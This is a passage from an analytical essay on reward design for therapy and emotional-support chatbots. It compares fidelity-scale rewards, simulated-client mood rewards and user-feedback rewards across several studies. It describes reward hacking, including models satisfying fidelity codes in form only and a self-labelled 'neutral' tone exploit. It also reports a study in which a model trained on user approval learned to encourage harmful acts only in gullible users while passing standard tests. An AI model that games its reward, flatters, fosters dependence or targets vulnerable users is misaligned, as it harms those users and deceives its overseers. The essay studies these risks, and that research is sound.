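| CTRS: agenda, pacing, strategy, techniques, homework | No | A therapist who just listens gets 0 on all five |

In the MITI manual, Moyers and colleagues describe the instrument as "of limited value" when the goal isn't a behavior, when the clinician doesn't want to steer the client toward any particular goal, or when the clinician is deliberately working only on the relationship or on what to discuss. A clinician may be right not to steer and still get low scores, partly because coders can't recognize change talk without knowing what the change is. If the goal is "becoming a better person," for example, a wish to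 eat less might count as change talk for one client but not for a client with anorexia.

For sessions with no behavior to change, Moyers and colleagues suggest that Partnership, Empathy and the counts of questions, reflections, and MI-adherent and non-adherent replies are still useful. A developer could reward only those. The Technical score would be meaningless, although it might look acceptable. Coders may rate Softening Sustain Talk highly when the client offers no sustain talk, so a counselor who ignores change altogether could get 5 on that scale and 1 for Cultivating Change Talk. The Technical score is the mean of the two, which would be 3, and that counts as "fair".

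Even the usable counts omit some ordinary expressions of kindness. For example, "Birthdays are always hard after a loss" would probably get no code, because version 4.2.1 no longer codes general statements of support.

The CTRS is a worse fit. The Beck Institute's form requires raters to score every item, using a general scale from poor to excellent if the descriptions don't suit a session. *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) also assigns 0 to any item that is absent. A therapist who listened perfectly but got zeros on five items and full marks on the other six would score 36 out of 66, below the 40 that CBT trials usually require. On the nine skills that TherapyGym rewarded, the same therapist could get at most 30 out of 54, or 0.56, which is below the trained policy's average of 0.59.

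The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) is more flexible than the rating form. It says therapists should notice when a patient needs to "ventilate," even if the talk seems unlikely to bring lasting relief. An experienced rater could take this need into account, but a judge prompted with only the score descriptions would not be told to.

A reply that scores well on both schemes might tell the grieving woman that part of her wants birthdays to hurt less, ask whether to make that today's focus, and suggest she write down her thoughts at dinner this week. It contains a complex reflection, a request for collaboration, an agenda and homework, but she never said she wanted to feel differently. Once "moving on" becomes the goal, a scorer may treat her memories of her father as sustain talk and mark the counselor down for exploring them.

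The schemes also conflict. An MI counselor gets credit for putting into words what a client has only implied. Young and Beck warn cognitive therapists against "clairvoyance," or volunteering a thought the patient hasn't mentioned. If a developer adds the two scores, training will favor whichever score is easier to raise.

A behavior-change goal can also come up later in a conversation. If she mentions that she has been drinking every evening since the funeral and wants to stop, the whole MITI becomes relevant. A scorer could therefore check for a goal before applying the change codes. It should check only the person's own messages, because otherwise the policy could earn the extra points by introducing a goal itself.

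### Ten moves, and how models use them

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, developed codes that don't belong to a single method of therapy. They based them on the MULTI-60, a list of 60 interventions from several schools of therapy that describes what therapists do without rating how well they do it. The ten moves are:

- inquiry, or asking for information or more depth;
- shared understanding, which covers reflecting, validating and normalizing;
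- interpretation, or suggesting a cause or pattern the client hasn't mentioned;
- challenge, or testing a belief;
- psychoeducation, or explaining how a problem or treatment works;
- goal setting;
- action planning;
- skill building;
- supporting change;
- process alignment, or checking how the conversation is going and repairing it if necessary.

A turn can contain several moves, and function matters more than grammar in classifying them. For example, a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge, though the MITI would usually code it as a question. The remark about birthdays after a loss would count as shared understanding.

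Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the codes labeled 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions. Their average agreement was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), and a classifier built on a language model agreed with them about as well (0.64). The psychologists' agreement was lower on sessions that a model had led without help (0.52), and very low for some moves, such as supporting change (0.19).

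Baldo and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra in two ways. In the first, the models read a human session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the second, they led whole sessions with simulated clients. The researchers repeated both tests with the moves available as tools and required the model to select at least one before writing its reply. The figures are the percentages of turns that contain each move, averaged over the three models.

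| Move | Human therapists | Continuing a human session | Same, with tools | Leading a session | Same, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

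Without tools, the models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists when they continued human sessions. When they led sessions themselves, they asked less often, though still far more often than the therapists did. Skill building almost disappeared in these sessions. The models would continue an exercise a human therapist had begun, but they hardly ever started one.

Part of the gap may come from the setup. The prompt limited the models to two sentences and one act per turn, and explicitly allowed a turn to be a single question with no preamble. The classifier's instructions also count a lone "okay" as shared understanding, which probably raises the figure for transcribed speech.

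The tools reduced the average deviation from the therapists' frequencies from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Putting the same descriptions in the prompt reduced it only to 7.3, although a prompt had worked well against confrontation in *Rolling With Resistance*. The size of the reduction also varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra's deviation fell from 9.3 to 2.2, but Sonnet's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5.

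Averaging the three models' frequencies before comparing them with the therapists' reduces the deviation from 8.3 to 4.5 points in the human sessions, but only from 5.8 to 4.8 in the sessions the models led. The smaller improvement is more relevant because a deployed chatbot leads its own sessions.

### Matching clinicians as a reward

Baldo and colleagues describe how models behave and don't prescribe how they should. They caution that a closer match to human therapists doesn't certify competence or safety. But a developer could easily turn their measure into a reward,

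R_match = −(1/K) Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|,

where qₖ is the share of the policy's turns that contain move *k*, pₖ is the share for clinicians, and K is the number of moves. A simple fidelity reward would instead be

R_fid = Σₖ wₖ qₖ,

with a positive weight wₖ for each approved move and a negative one for each disapproved move.

If shared understanding has a positive weight, R_fid keeps rising until every turn contains it, while R_match is highest when 56.6% of turns do. Under R_match, a policy that uses it in 90% of turns loses as much reward as one that uses it in about 23%. Matching therefore works like the target bands described earlier, but with a single target value for each move.

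Like a target band, R_match depends only on totals, so reordering the same turns doesn't change it. A plan for getting through next year's birthday would earn the same reward whether it came first or last among the replies to the grieving woman.

Two of Baldo and colleagues' examples show why the order matters. In one session, a human therapist planned an action 42% of the way through, then spent about 55 turns mostly asking questions. The client eventually disclosed having thoughts of suicide about once a month, usually on a weekend. The therapist then returned to planning how the client would respond the next time. In a session led by GLM 5.2, the model planned actions at 53%, 58%, 62%, 67%, 69% and 91%. The researchers describe this pattern as an "anxiety to take action."

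A developer could match frequencies separately for the beginning, middle and end of a session. That would discourage planning in the first reply, but it wouldn't show whether a particular client was ready for a plan. Comparing moves turn by turn is more precise. In human sessions, at least one of a model's four attempts matched the therapist's move 63% of the time with the tools and 55% without. However, turn-by-turn comparison has the same weakness as MIThinker's strategy reward, since other moves might have been just as good as the therapist's.

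The average mix of moves in these sessions also isn't a standard for comforting someone who is grieving, since the therapists practiced CBT and related behavioral therapies and some of the sessions may have been training demonstrations. If the reward compares frequencies within each session, the policy will learn to use the same mix with every client. If it pools many sessions, the policy could match the average by questioning some people constantly and only reflecting with others.

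Rare moves have almost no effect on the reward. The therapists used process alignment in 2.7% of turns, so a policy that never detected or repaired a misunderstanding would lose only about a quarter of a percentage point. An inaccurate reflection would not lower the reward, because it would still count as shared understanding.

### Revising replies before the person sees them

Developers can also use fidelity codes without training on them. In *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted each reply and another judged it against the MITI, using the four most recent turns. If the draft fell below a threshold on any measure, the judge sent back an instruction, such as to ask fewer questions, and the first model revised the reply once. Each threshold was halfway between the average scores of good and poor human sessions.

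The judge also scored the finished conversations, which were with simulated clients. These results are for GPT-6-Sol as the counselor.

| Measure | No judge | MITI judge | Good human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.19 | 5.62 | 0.88 |
| Complex reflections, share of reflections | 77% | 81% | 54% |
| Partnership | 4.55 | 4.97 | 3.69 |
| Empathy | 4.63 | 4.90 | 3.62 |

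The judge with the detailed rubric sent back 33% of replies, while a judge with only general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy sent back 0.4%.

The reflection-to-question ratio of 5.62 is nearly three times the MITI's level for good practice and more than six times the figure for good human sessions. Reflections per turn rose by half, but the ratio increased more because questions per turn fell by half. When the ratio is low, the judge's instruction is to replace at least one question with a statement. In one of its examples, "What do you think is holding you back from making a change?" becomes an offer to look at the difficulty together. Kim and colleagues also wrote an instruction for replies that need more questions, but it evidently didn't keep the ratio near the human level.

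The human ratings are more informative than the judge's scores because the same judge requested the revisions and scored the results. Sixty mental health professionals gave revised replies higher average ratings than first drafts for empathy (4.37 against 4.09), safety (4.43 against 4.03) and how actionable they were (3.43 against 2.92). A clinician on the research team compared 48 pairs and found 30 revisions better, 8 about the same and 10 worse.

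Some of the worse revisions dropped a useful open question. In one case, a client felt motivated to track their blood glucose, and the draft asked what changes they were considering. The revision instead praised their commitment and offered to explore the options "together" and "at your pace." The judge's instructions recommend both phrases as signs of partnership, so a single revision can replace a good question with wording that only sounds collaborative.

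Kim and colleagues present PAIR-SAFE as a tool for mental health support, but they tested it on conversations with a behavior to change. They took the clients' themes from MI transcripts and gave the counselor model a target behavior for every conversation. They did not test it on messages like the one about the birthday dinner.

The judge was also tested on single answers to mental health questions, which are closer to general emotional support. Good answers scored higher than poor ones for Empathy (3.4 against 2.7) and Partnership (2.7 against 2.1), but both averaged 0.47 complex reflections. This supports keeping the relational ratings when there is no behavior to change, but gives less reason to keep the counts. However, the clearest difference was in Softening Sustain Talk, which should matter little in a single answer, so the judge may be giving higher ratings on every scale to answers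 that make a good general impression.

### Run-time checks compared with training

Checking replies at run time takes more computation per conversation and makes the person wait longer, because every reply needs a call to the judge and, in this test, a third also needed a second draft. The corrections don't update the counselor model, so it will make the same mistakes in the next conversation. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and no real clients took part, so it is unknown which approach produces better counseling.

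Using the judge at run time gives its errors less opportunity to accumulate than using it in training. A run-time check may let a bad reply through, but it doesn't make similar replies more common, as training can. Limiting the system to one revision also limits how far a reply can move toward whatever the judge overrates. When Kim and colleagues allowed more rounds of revision, scores did not improve significantly, and the wording became more generic.

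Run-time checks are also easier to inspect and adapt. A reviewer can compare the draft, the instruction and the revision to see what the judge changed. For the woman who laid a place for her father, a developer could turn off the items about behavior change and keep those for empathy, partnership and unwanted advice. A policy trained to find goals might still suggest one to her, even if nobody was scoring the conversation.

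## Is rewarding process safer than rewarding a better mood?

Rewarding process probably carries less risk of flattery and premature comfort than rewarding a better mood, since a fidelity score doesn't rise just because the client cheers up. It protects less against avoiding hard subjects, and almost not at all against a client's growing dependence on the chatbot. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies described here trains the same model once on fidelity and once on mood and compares the harms.

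| Reward | What it measures | Who supplies the evidence | Easy way to game it | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity score | What the counselor does | A judge reading the transcript | Use the form of a technique without the substance | Anything the scheme doesn't code |
| Simulated client's mood | How the client feels | The language model playing the client | Say whatever this client wants to hear | Comfort that is unfounded or doesn't last |
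| Users' ratings | Whether the user liked the reply | The user | Please users who approve of harmful replies | Harm to a small group, or harm that appears later |
| Change talk | What the client says about changing | The client, real or simulated | Press the client to agree | Agreement with no intention behind it |

### The strongest case for rewarding mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the mood of simulated clients. Each client has a personality, a backstory and a hidden wish for the conversation. After every reply, the language model playing the client works out how the reply would make that person feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the conversation is

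R = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the score at the end. A reply that saddens the client for a while therefore need not cost anything if the conversation ends well. (The researchers also describe using the running score at intermediate steps, which would weaken this advantage.)

Because of the clients' hidden wishes, a policy that simply flattered everyone would lose reward in many scenarios. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the client wants help reflecting on their own part in what happened. In another 66, the client wants a critical analysis of the problem, and in 64 more, the client wants deep empathy and not just comfort.

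An outcome reward also leaves the method open. The woman who laid a place for her dead father doesn't need an agenda, and a reward based on how she feels afterwards wouldn't push a policy to set one. Clients can also react to mistakes that a fidelity scorer misses. The teenager whose frustration a model attributed to the parents would probably object, lowering the mood score even though the reply looked like a reflection. Since fidelity is only weakly linked to outcomes among human therapists, a developer with a trustworthy measure of wellbeing would have good reason to reward that instead. Ideally, the measure would be a real person's distress some weeks later, reported to someone other than the chatbot.

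RLVER's measure falls far short of that ideal. In 66 scenarios the client wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they want sincere praise, which together make up about a quarter of the training set. The reward in these scenarios depends on satisfying the wish, whether or not the client was at fault.

The best version raised the average final score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut the share of conversations ending with a score below 10 from 76% to 9%. However, the same language model played the clients in training and testing by default, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model responds to. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives them through explicit steps. A reviewer can check those steps, but not whether a real person would have felt the same way.

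Praise and what the researchers call deep empathy both became more common during training. They interpret this as a move toward genuine empathy, but they didn't count deserved and undeserved praise separately. Their deep-empathy category also includes agreeing with the client through self-disclosure and telling the supporter's own story. A language model has no such story, so some of the increase could come from invented experiences.

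Training with a client that was harder to please did not help. The researchers tried a version that hid its wishes more strictly and responded well to 33% of support strategies instead of 52%. The policy trained with it scored lower than the policy trained with the original client, both on the standard test (66.4 against 79.2) and on a test with the harder clients (44.7 against 59.6). A weak policy has little to learn from if it rarely earns a good score.

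### Rewarding progress after each reply

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward the change in a simulated client's state from one turn to the next. Three numbers represent the client's unmet needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and all three are zero when the needs are fully met. The distance from that point is

φ = √(x² + y² + z²),

and the reward for reply *t* is the amount by which it shortens the distance:

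r_t = φ_{t−1} − φ_t.

Suppose the woman with the difficult mother starts with needs of 4, 7 and 4. The first reply recognizes how exhausting the calls are. The second offers to help her limit them, but misses that they frighten her. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cognitive, affective, proactive | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 7, 4 | 9 | |
| After the first reply | 4, 2, 4 | 6 | 3 |
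| After the second reply | 6, 2, 3 | 7 | −1 |

The second reply loses reward even though the client is still better off than at the start. The rewards add up to 2, her total progress from 9 to 7, so a policy gains nothing by upsetting a client and then comforting them. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding the change in distance worked better than rewarding the current distance, which gives a poor reply credit for progress that earlier replies made.

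Each reply also gets some credit or blame for what follows. Future rewards shrink by 5% per turn, so the first reply's return is 3 + 0.95 × (−1), or 2.05. Training gives equal weight to a reply's return and its immediate reward. The immediate reward could discourage useful questions, because opening a painful subject may increase the distance before reducing it.

MICA did better than GRPO on a benchmark built from the same framework as the training environment. GRPO received the same progress scores, summed into a single number per conversation.

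| Model | Untrained | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Gains on two other tests of emotional intelligence were much smaller, between 1.3 and 4.2 points. Training with three different judges changed the main benchmark score by at most 2.7 points, so the result doesn't depend much on which judge is used. But all these tests measure emotional skill, and a policy could improve on them while becoming more flattering or making users more dependent on it.

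MICA's reward resembles a fidelity score, except that it judges replies by what this client needs instead of what a treatment manual prescribes. The judge rates each reply for the three kinds of empathy, and MICA uses those ratings as the change in the client's state. The reward doesn't separately measure how the client feels, so it is less of an outcome reward than it first appears. MICA's advantage over GRPO comes from assigning credit to the right replies, and developers could try the same method with fidelity codes.

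### What user feedback taught a therapy chatbot

An earlier experiment shows that rewarding approval can make a chatbot's replies harmful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In their therapy-like setting, a user confides a strong temptation, such as drug use, theft or violence, and the chatbot replies once. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them to act on the temptation.

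The researchers then made only 2% of users reward such replies, and gave these users profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and responded appropriately to nearly everyone else. It could learn to target them from other cues, without being told that they were gullible.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. An average mood score would also hide the problem, and might rise, because the affected users liked the replies.

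Mixing ordinary safety examples into training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but the policy could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that passed. Using a fidelity judge only as a filter on a mood reward would likely have a similar problem.

A pure fidelity reward removes the incentive to target these users, since their approval is not rewarded. That incentive could return if the judge reads the whole transcript and gives higher marks when the client sounds grateful. A developer could test for this by replacing the client's thanks with neutral replies and scoring the session again.

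Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test the models with real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers. That study supports the general mechanism in a lower-stakes setting. None of the later studies described here repeats the therapy experiment, so the targeting of vulnerable clients has not been confirmed with real people or current models.

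### Which harms would a fidelity reward catch?

A fidelity reward would catch some flattery, because the MITI gives no credit for vague praise. But a lenient judge might count "You're a wonderfully patient daughter" as an affirmation, since it names a strength. Flattery can also mean endorsing a harmful plan, which MITI behavior counts can miss, as the tradeoff between persistence and attunement showed.

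Premature comfort is easier to discourage if the scheme penalizes it. The MITI usually neither rewards nor penalizes general reassurance. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter judge to train a health coach. The judge labels each sentence with one of 17 functions, eight of which count against the coach, including reassurance, premature planning, parroting and distorted reflection.

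Before labeling the reply, this judge classifies the client as, for instance, ambivalent, resistant or emotional, so it can penalize pushing for change while the client is still upset. Treating reassurance as a fault could go too far with the grieving woman, who might reasonably want some, but of the rewards described here, this one protects most directly against comforting people too early.

It is harder to detect when a policy avoids difficult subjects. If a client mentions being afraid of her husband and then talks about work, a policy can reflect everything she says about work and score well on the counts without asking about her husband. The CTRS's item on key thoughts might penalize this, but in TherapyGym, higher skill scores alone did not prevent missed crises. A mood reward would probably be worse, since asking about her husband may upset her.

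### Dependence builds between sessions

Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops calling his friends. Each conversation could get top scores for empathy and partnership. His withdrawal would be visible only over weeks, but the fidelity scores described here cover a session or less. Even PRMB, whose cases span six sessions, tests only single replies.

Some codes might slow the client's growing reliance. CBT homework gives clients things to do without the therapist, and counselors earn credit on the MITI for emphasizing the client's autonomy. But neither scheme measures whether the client is seeing anyone else. Good technique could even increase the reliance, because a skilled listener who is available every night is easier to rely on than a clumsy one.

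A mood reward may encourage dependence, depending on how developers add it up. Suppose each conversation lifts a client's mood by 20 points. The total reward is 600 points if the client comes back for 30 evenings, but only 60 if he recovers and leaves after three. Training on the total would therefore strongly favor keeping him coming back, while training on the average per conversation would not. RLVER treats each conversation separately, so getting a client to return can't increase the policy's reward.

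RLVER still somewhat encourages closeness. The policy's goal, as stated in its prompt, is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer." Wang, Ma and colleagues also evaluated the trained models on several scales, one of which gives its top mark only for a unique role developed with a user over a long time, such as a "close buddy." Neither the prompt nor the scale shows that anyone became dependent, but it would be hard to count dependence as a failure in such an evaluation.

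To detect dependence, a developer would have to follow the same people over time. The developer could measure how often they use the chatbot when distressed, how much contact they have with other people, and how they cope when the chatbot is unavailable. Heavy use alone would not be enough to show dependence, because someone may use a chatbot more during a bad month without relying on it afterwards.

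### Change talk as a middle case

The MISC codes the client's change talk as part of the counseling process, but *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) calls it a key outcome of an MI conversation. Rewarding change talk is an attractive compromise because the reward depends on the client's response but not on the client's mood.

A counselor can easily raise the share of change talk by pressuring the client. The coding instructions that Zhu and colleagues use for their simulated clients count mere agreement with the counselor's change talk as change talk. If the counselor says "You do want to be around for your children," an answer of "Of course" counts. In a session with six statements for changing and six against, four such exchanges would raise the share of change talk from 50% to 62.5%, although the client has volunteered nothing new.

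The instructions also count each different reason separately, so a policy could keep asking "What else?" to lengthen the list. A long list is a poor target because the amount of change talk did not predict later behavior in the meta-analysis of motivational interviewing.

A developer could exclude change talk that the counselor supplied or prompted with advice. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* takes a similar approach in its analysis of dialogue systems and human counselors.

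The 2025 study reports both the total amount of change talk and the percentage that followed a counselor's advice, and it interprets leading with advice as a sign of weak MI. It also found that sessions with human counselors had more change talk than sessions with the dialogue systems, at over 20 statements per session. Part of the gap is probably because the human sessions were spoken and the dialogue-system sessions were typed, so a target taken from human transcripts could push a text-based policy to elicit too many change-talk statements.

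Simulated clients can also supply change talk too easily. Long and colleagues address both problems. They reward the MITI's rating of how well the coach cultivates change talk, which doesn't require the client to produce any, along with its ratings for softening sustain talk and for empathy. They also train the simulated client to be difficult. Training makes the client more likely to send the messages that lead to worse coaching, so it keeps exposing the coach's current weaknesses.

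Their method gives a good question credit for what comes after it. At chosen points the coach tries several replies, the client answers each in several ways, and the conversation continues along every branch. A reply's value is its own rating plus the discounted average value of what follows. Ignoring the discount, a question rated 3 that leads to replies rated 5 and 4 is worth 3 + 4.5 = 7.5, while a reflection rated 4 that leads to replies rated 3 and 2 is worth 4 + 2.5 = 6.5.

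Long and colleagues report that training both the coach and the client improved coaching more than training only one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with RLVER's poor results from harder clients, because here the difficulty grows with the coach's skill. But a client trained to lower the coach's scores might do so by behaving in ways that real clients never would.

### Scoring the reasoning and the reply together

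Several researchers combine more than one kind of reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, trained a model to analyze the conversation, infer the client's emotional state from the text and sometimes a photograph, choose a strategy, and then reply. A single judge scores all four parts:

- 0.5 for each correct reasoning step, up to 1.5;
- 0.5 if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply;
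- 1 if the output contains every required part.

The PEER paper calls the second item an outcome reward, but it rates the reply rather than the effect on the client, so in counseling terms PEER combines two process rewards. Using one judge for both reduces contradictions, such as reasoning that calls for soothing followed by a top-scored reply full of practical advice.

On test examples, the judge caught 67% of the wrong conversation analyses, 43% of the wrong strategies, and only 30% of the wrong readings of the client's emotions. A policy that misreads the client's emotions would therefore usually still get its half point.

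Reinforcement learning also made the replies repetitive, so the researchers divide the reward by a factor that grows with an output's similarity to the policy's other attempts or to the earlier conversation. For long outputs, a similarity of 0.5 to the other attempts and 0.2 to the conversation would reduce a perfect reward of 3 to 3 ÷ (1.5 × 1.2), or about 1.67. With this change, a diversity score rose from 67.9 to 78.5.

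PEER's reward did not include the client's mood, yet PEER scored 85.1 on the kind of simulated emotion score that RLVER uses as its reward, compared with 72.5 for the untrained model with a plain prompt. Rewarding good conduct evidently doesn't have to conflict with improving mood, at least with simulated clients.

The researchers also tested the model on 104 messages that disclosed a crisis. Before training, it directed the person to outside help, such as a professional, a hotline or someone they trust, in 9.6% of its replies. This rose to 40.4% after supervised training, then fell to 30.8% after reinforcement learning. The drop could be due to chance, but the reward doesn't specifically credit directing people to outside help. That omission matters for people's dependence on the model as well as their safety.

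Adding more reward terms doesn't help if one of them is easy to satisfy. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) combined rewards for text quality, emotional tone, relevance, empathy and sentiment, partly to prevent reward hacking. The model labels the emotion of its own reply, and training raised the accuracy of these labels from 67% to 99%. But "neutral" was the most common label for therapists in the training data, so a policy could do well on the emotional tone reward by choosing "neutral" nearly every time.

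### Phasing out the process reward

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied a combination of process and outcome rewards in video editing. A model made movie trailers by inspecting footage and using editing tools over dozens of turns. One judge rated each action, and a separate procedure scored the finished work. Training used

A = A_outcome + λ A_process,

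where each A measures how far a score is above or below the average of comparable attempts, and λ is the weight of the process reward. In one version λ stayed at 0.5. In another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training | Overall score | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With fixed process reward | 0.334 | 44.1% |
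| With process reward phased out | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process score kept rising while the outcome score fell. The model inspected more footage and reasoned for longer, which the judge rewarded, but it often used up its allowance before delivering anything. Phasing out the process reward kept most of the early benefit. The advantage over the outcome reward alone was largest on the longest task, where individual runs mixed good and bad actions the most.

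The warning applies to counseling. A policy could keep raising its fidelity score by producing well-formed reflections without ever reaching what the client came to talk about. Developers therefore need a separate measure of whether the conversation achieved anything. The finding that process rewards help most in long tasks probably applies too, since long counseling sessions pose the same credit-assignment problem.

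The schedule is riskier to copy. Zhao and colleagues could end training with the outcome reward alone because they had a released trailer to compare with the finished work. A counseling developer who did the same would usually finish training on a simulated client's mood, and the policy could relearn flattery in the last updates. It would be safer to keep penalties for serious faults throughout training and phase out only the credit for particular techniques, though none of these studies tests that.

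Averaging the two rewards creates a different problem, because a high mood score can make up for low fidelity. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 for fidelity and 0.9 for mood, while an accurate reflection scores 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights, both average 0.6, and any extra weight on mood puts the flattering reply ahead.

Long and colleagues avoid such trades among their three MITI ratings by training on a pair of replies only if one is at least as good as the other on every rating and better on at least one. Applied to fidelity and mood, this rule would discard the pair above and any other pair on which the two measures disagree. This would leave fewer training examples, and it wouldn't help with dependence, which neither measure detects.
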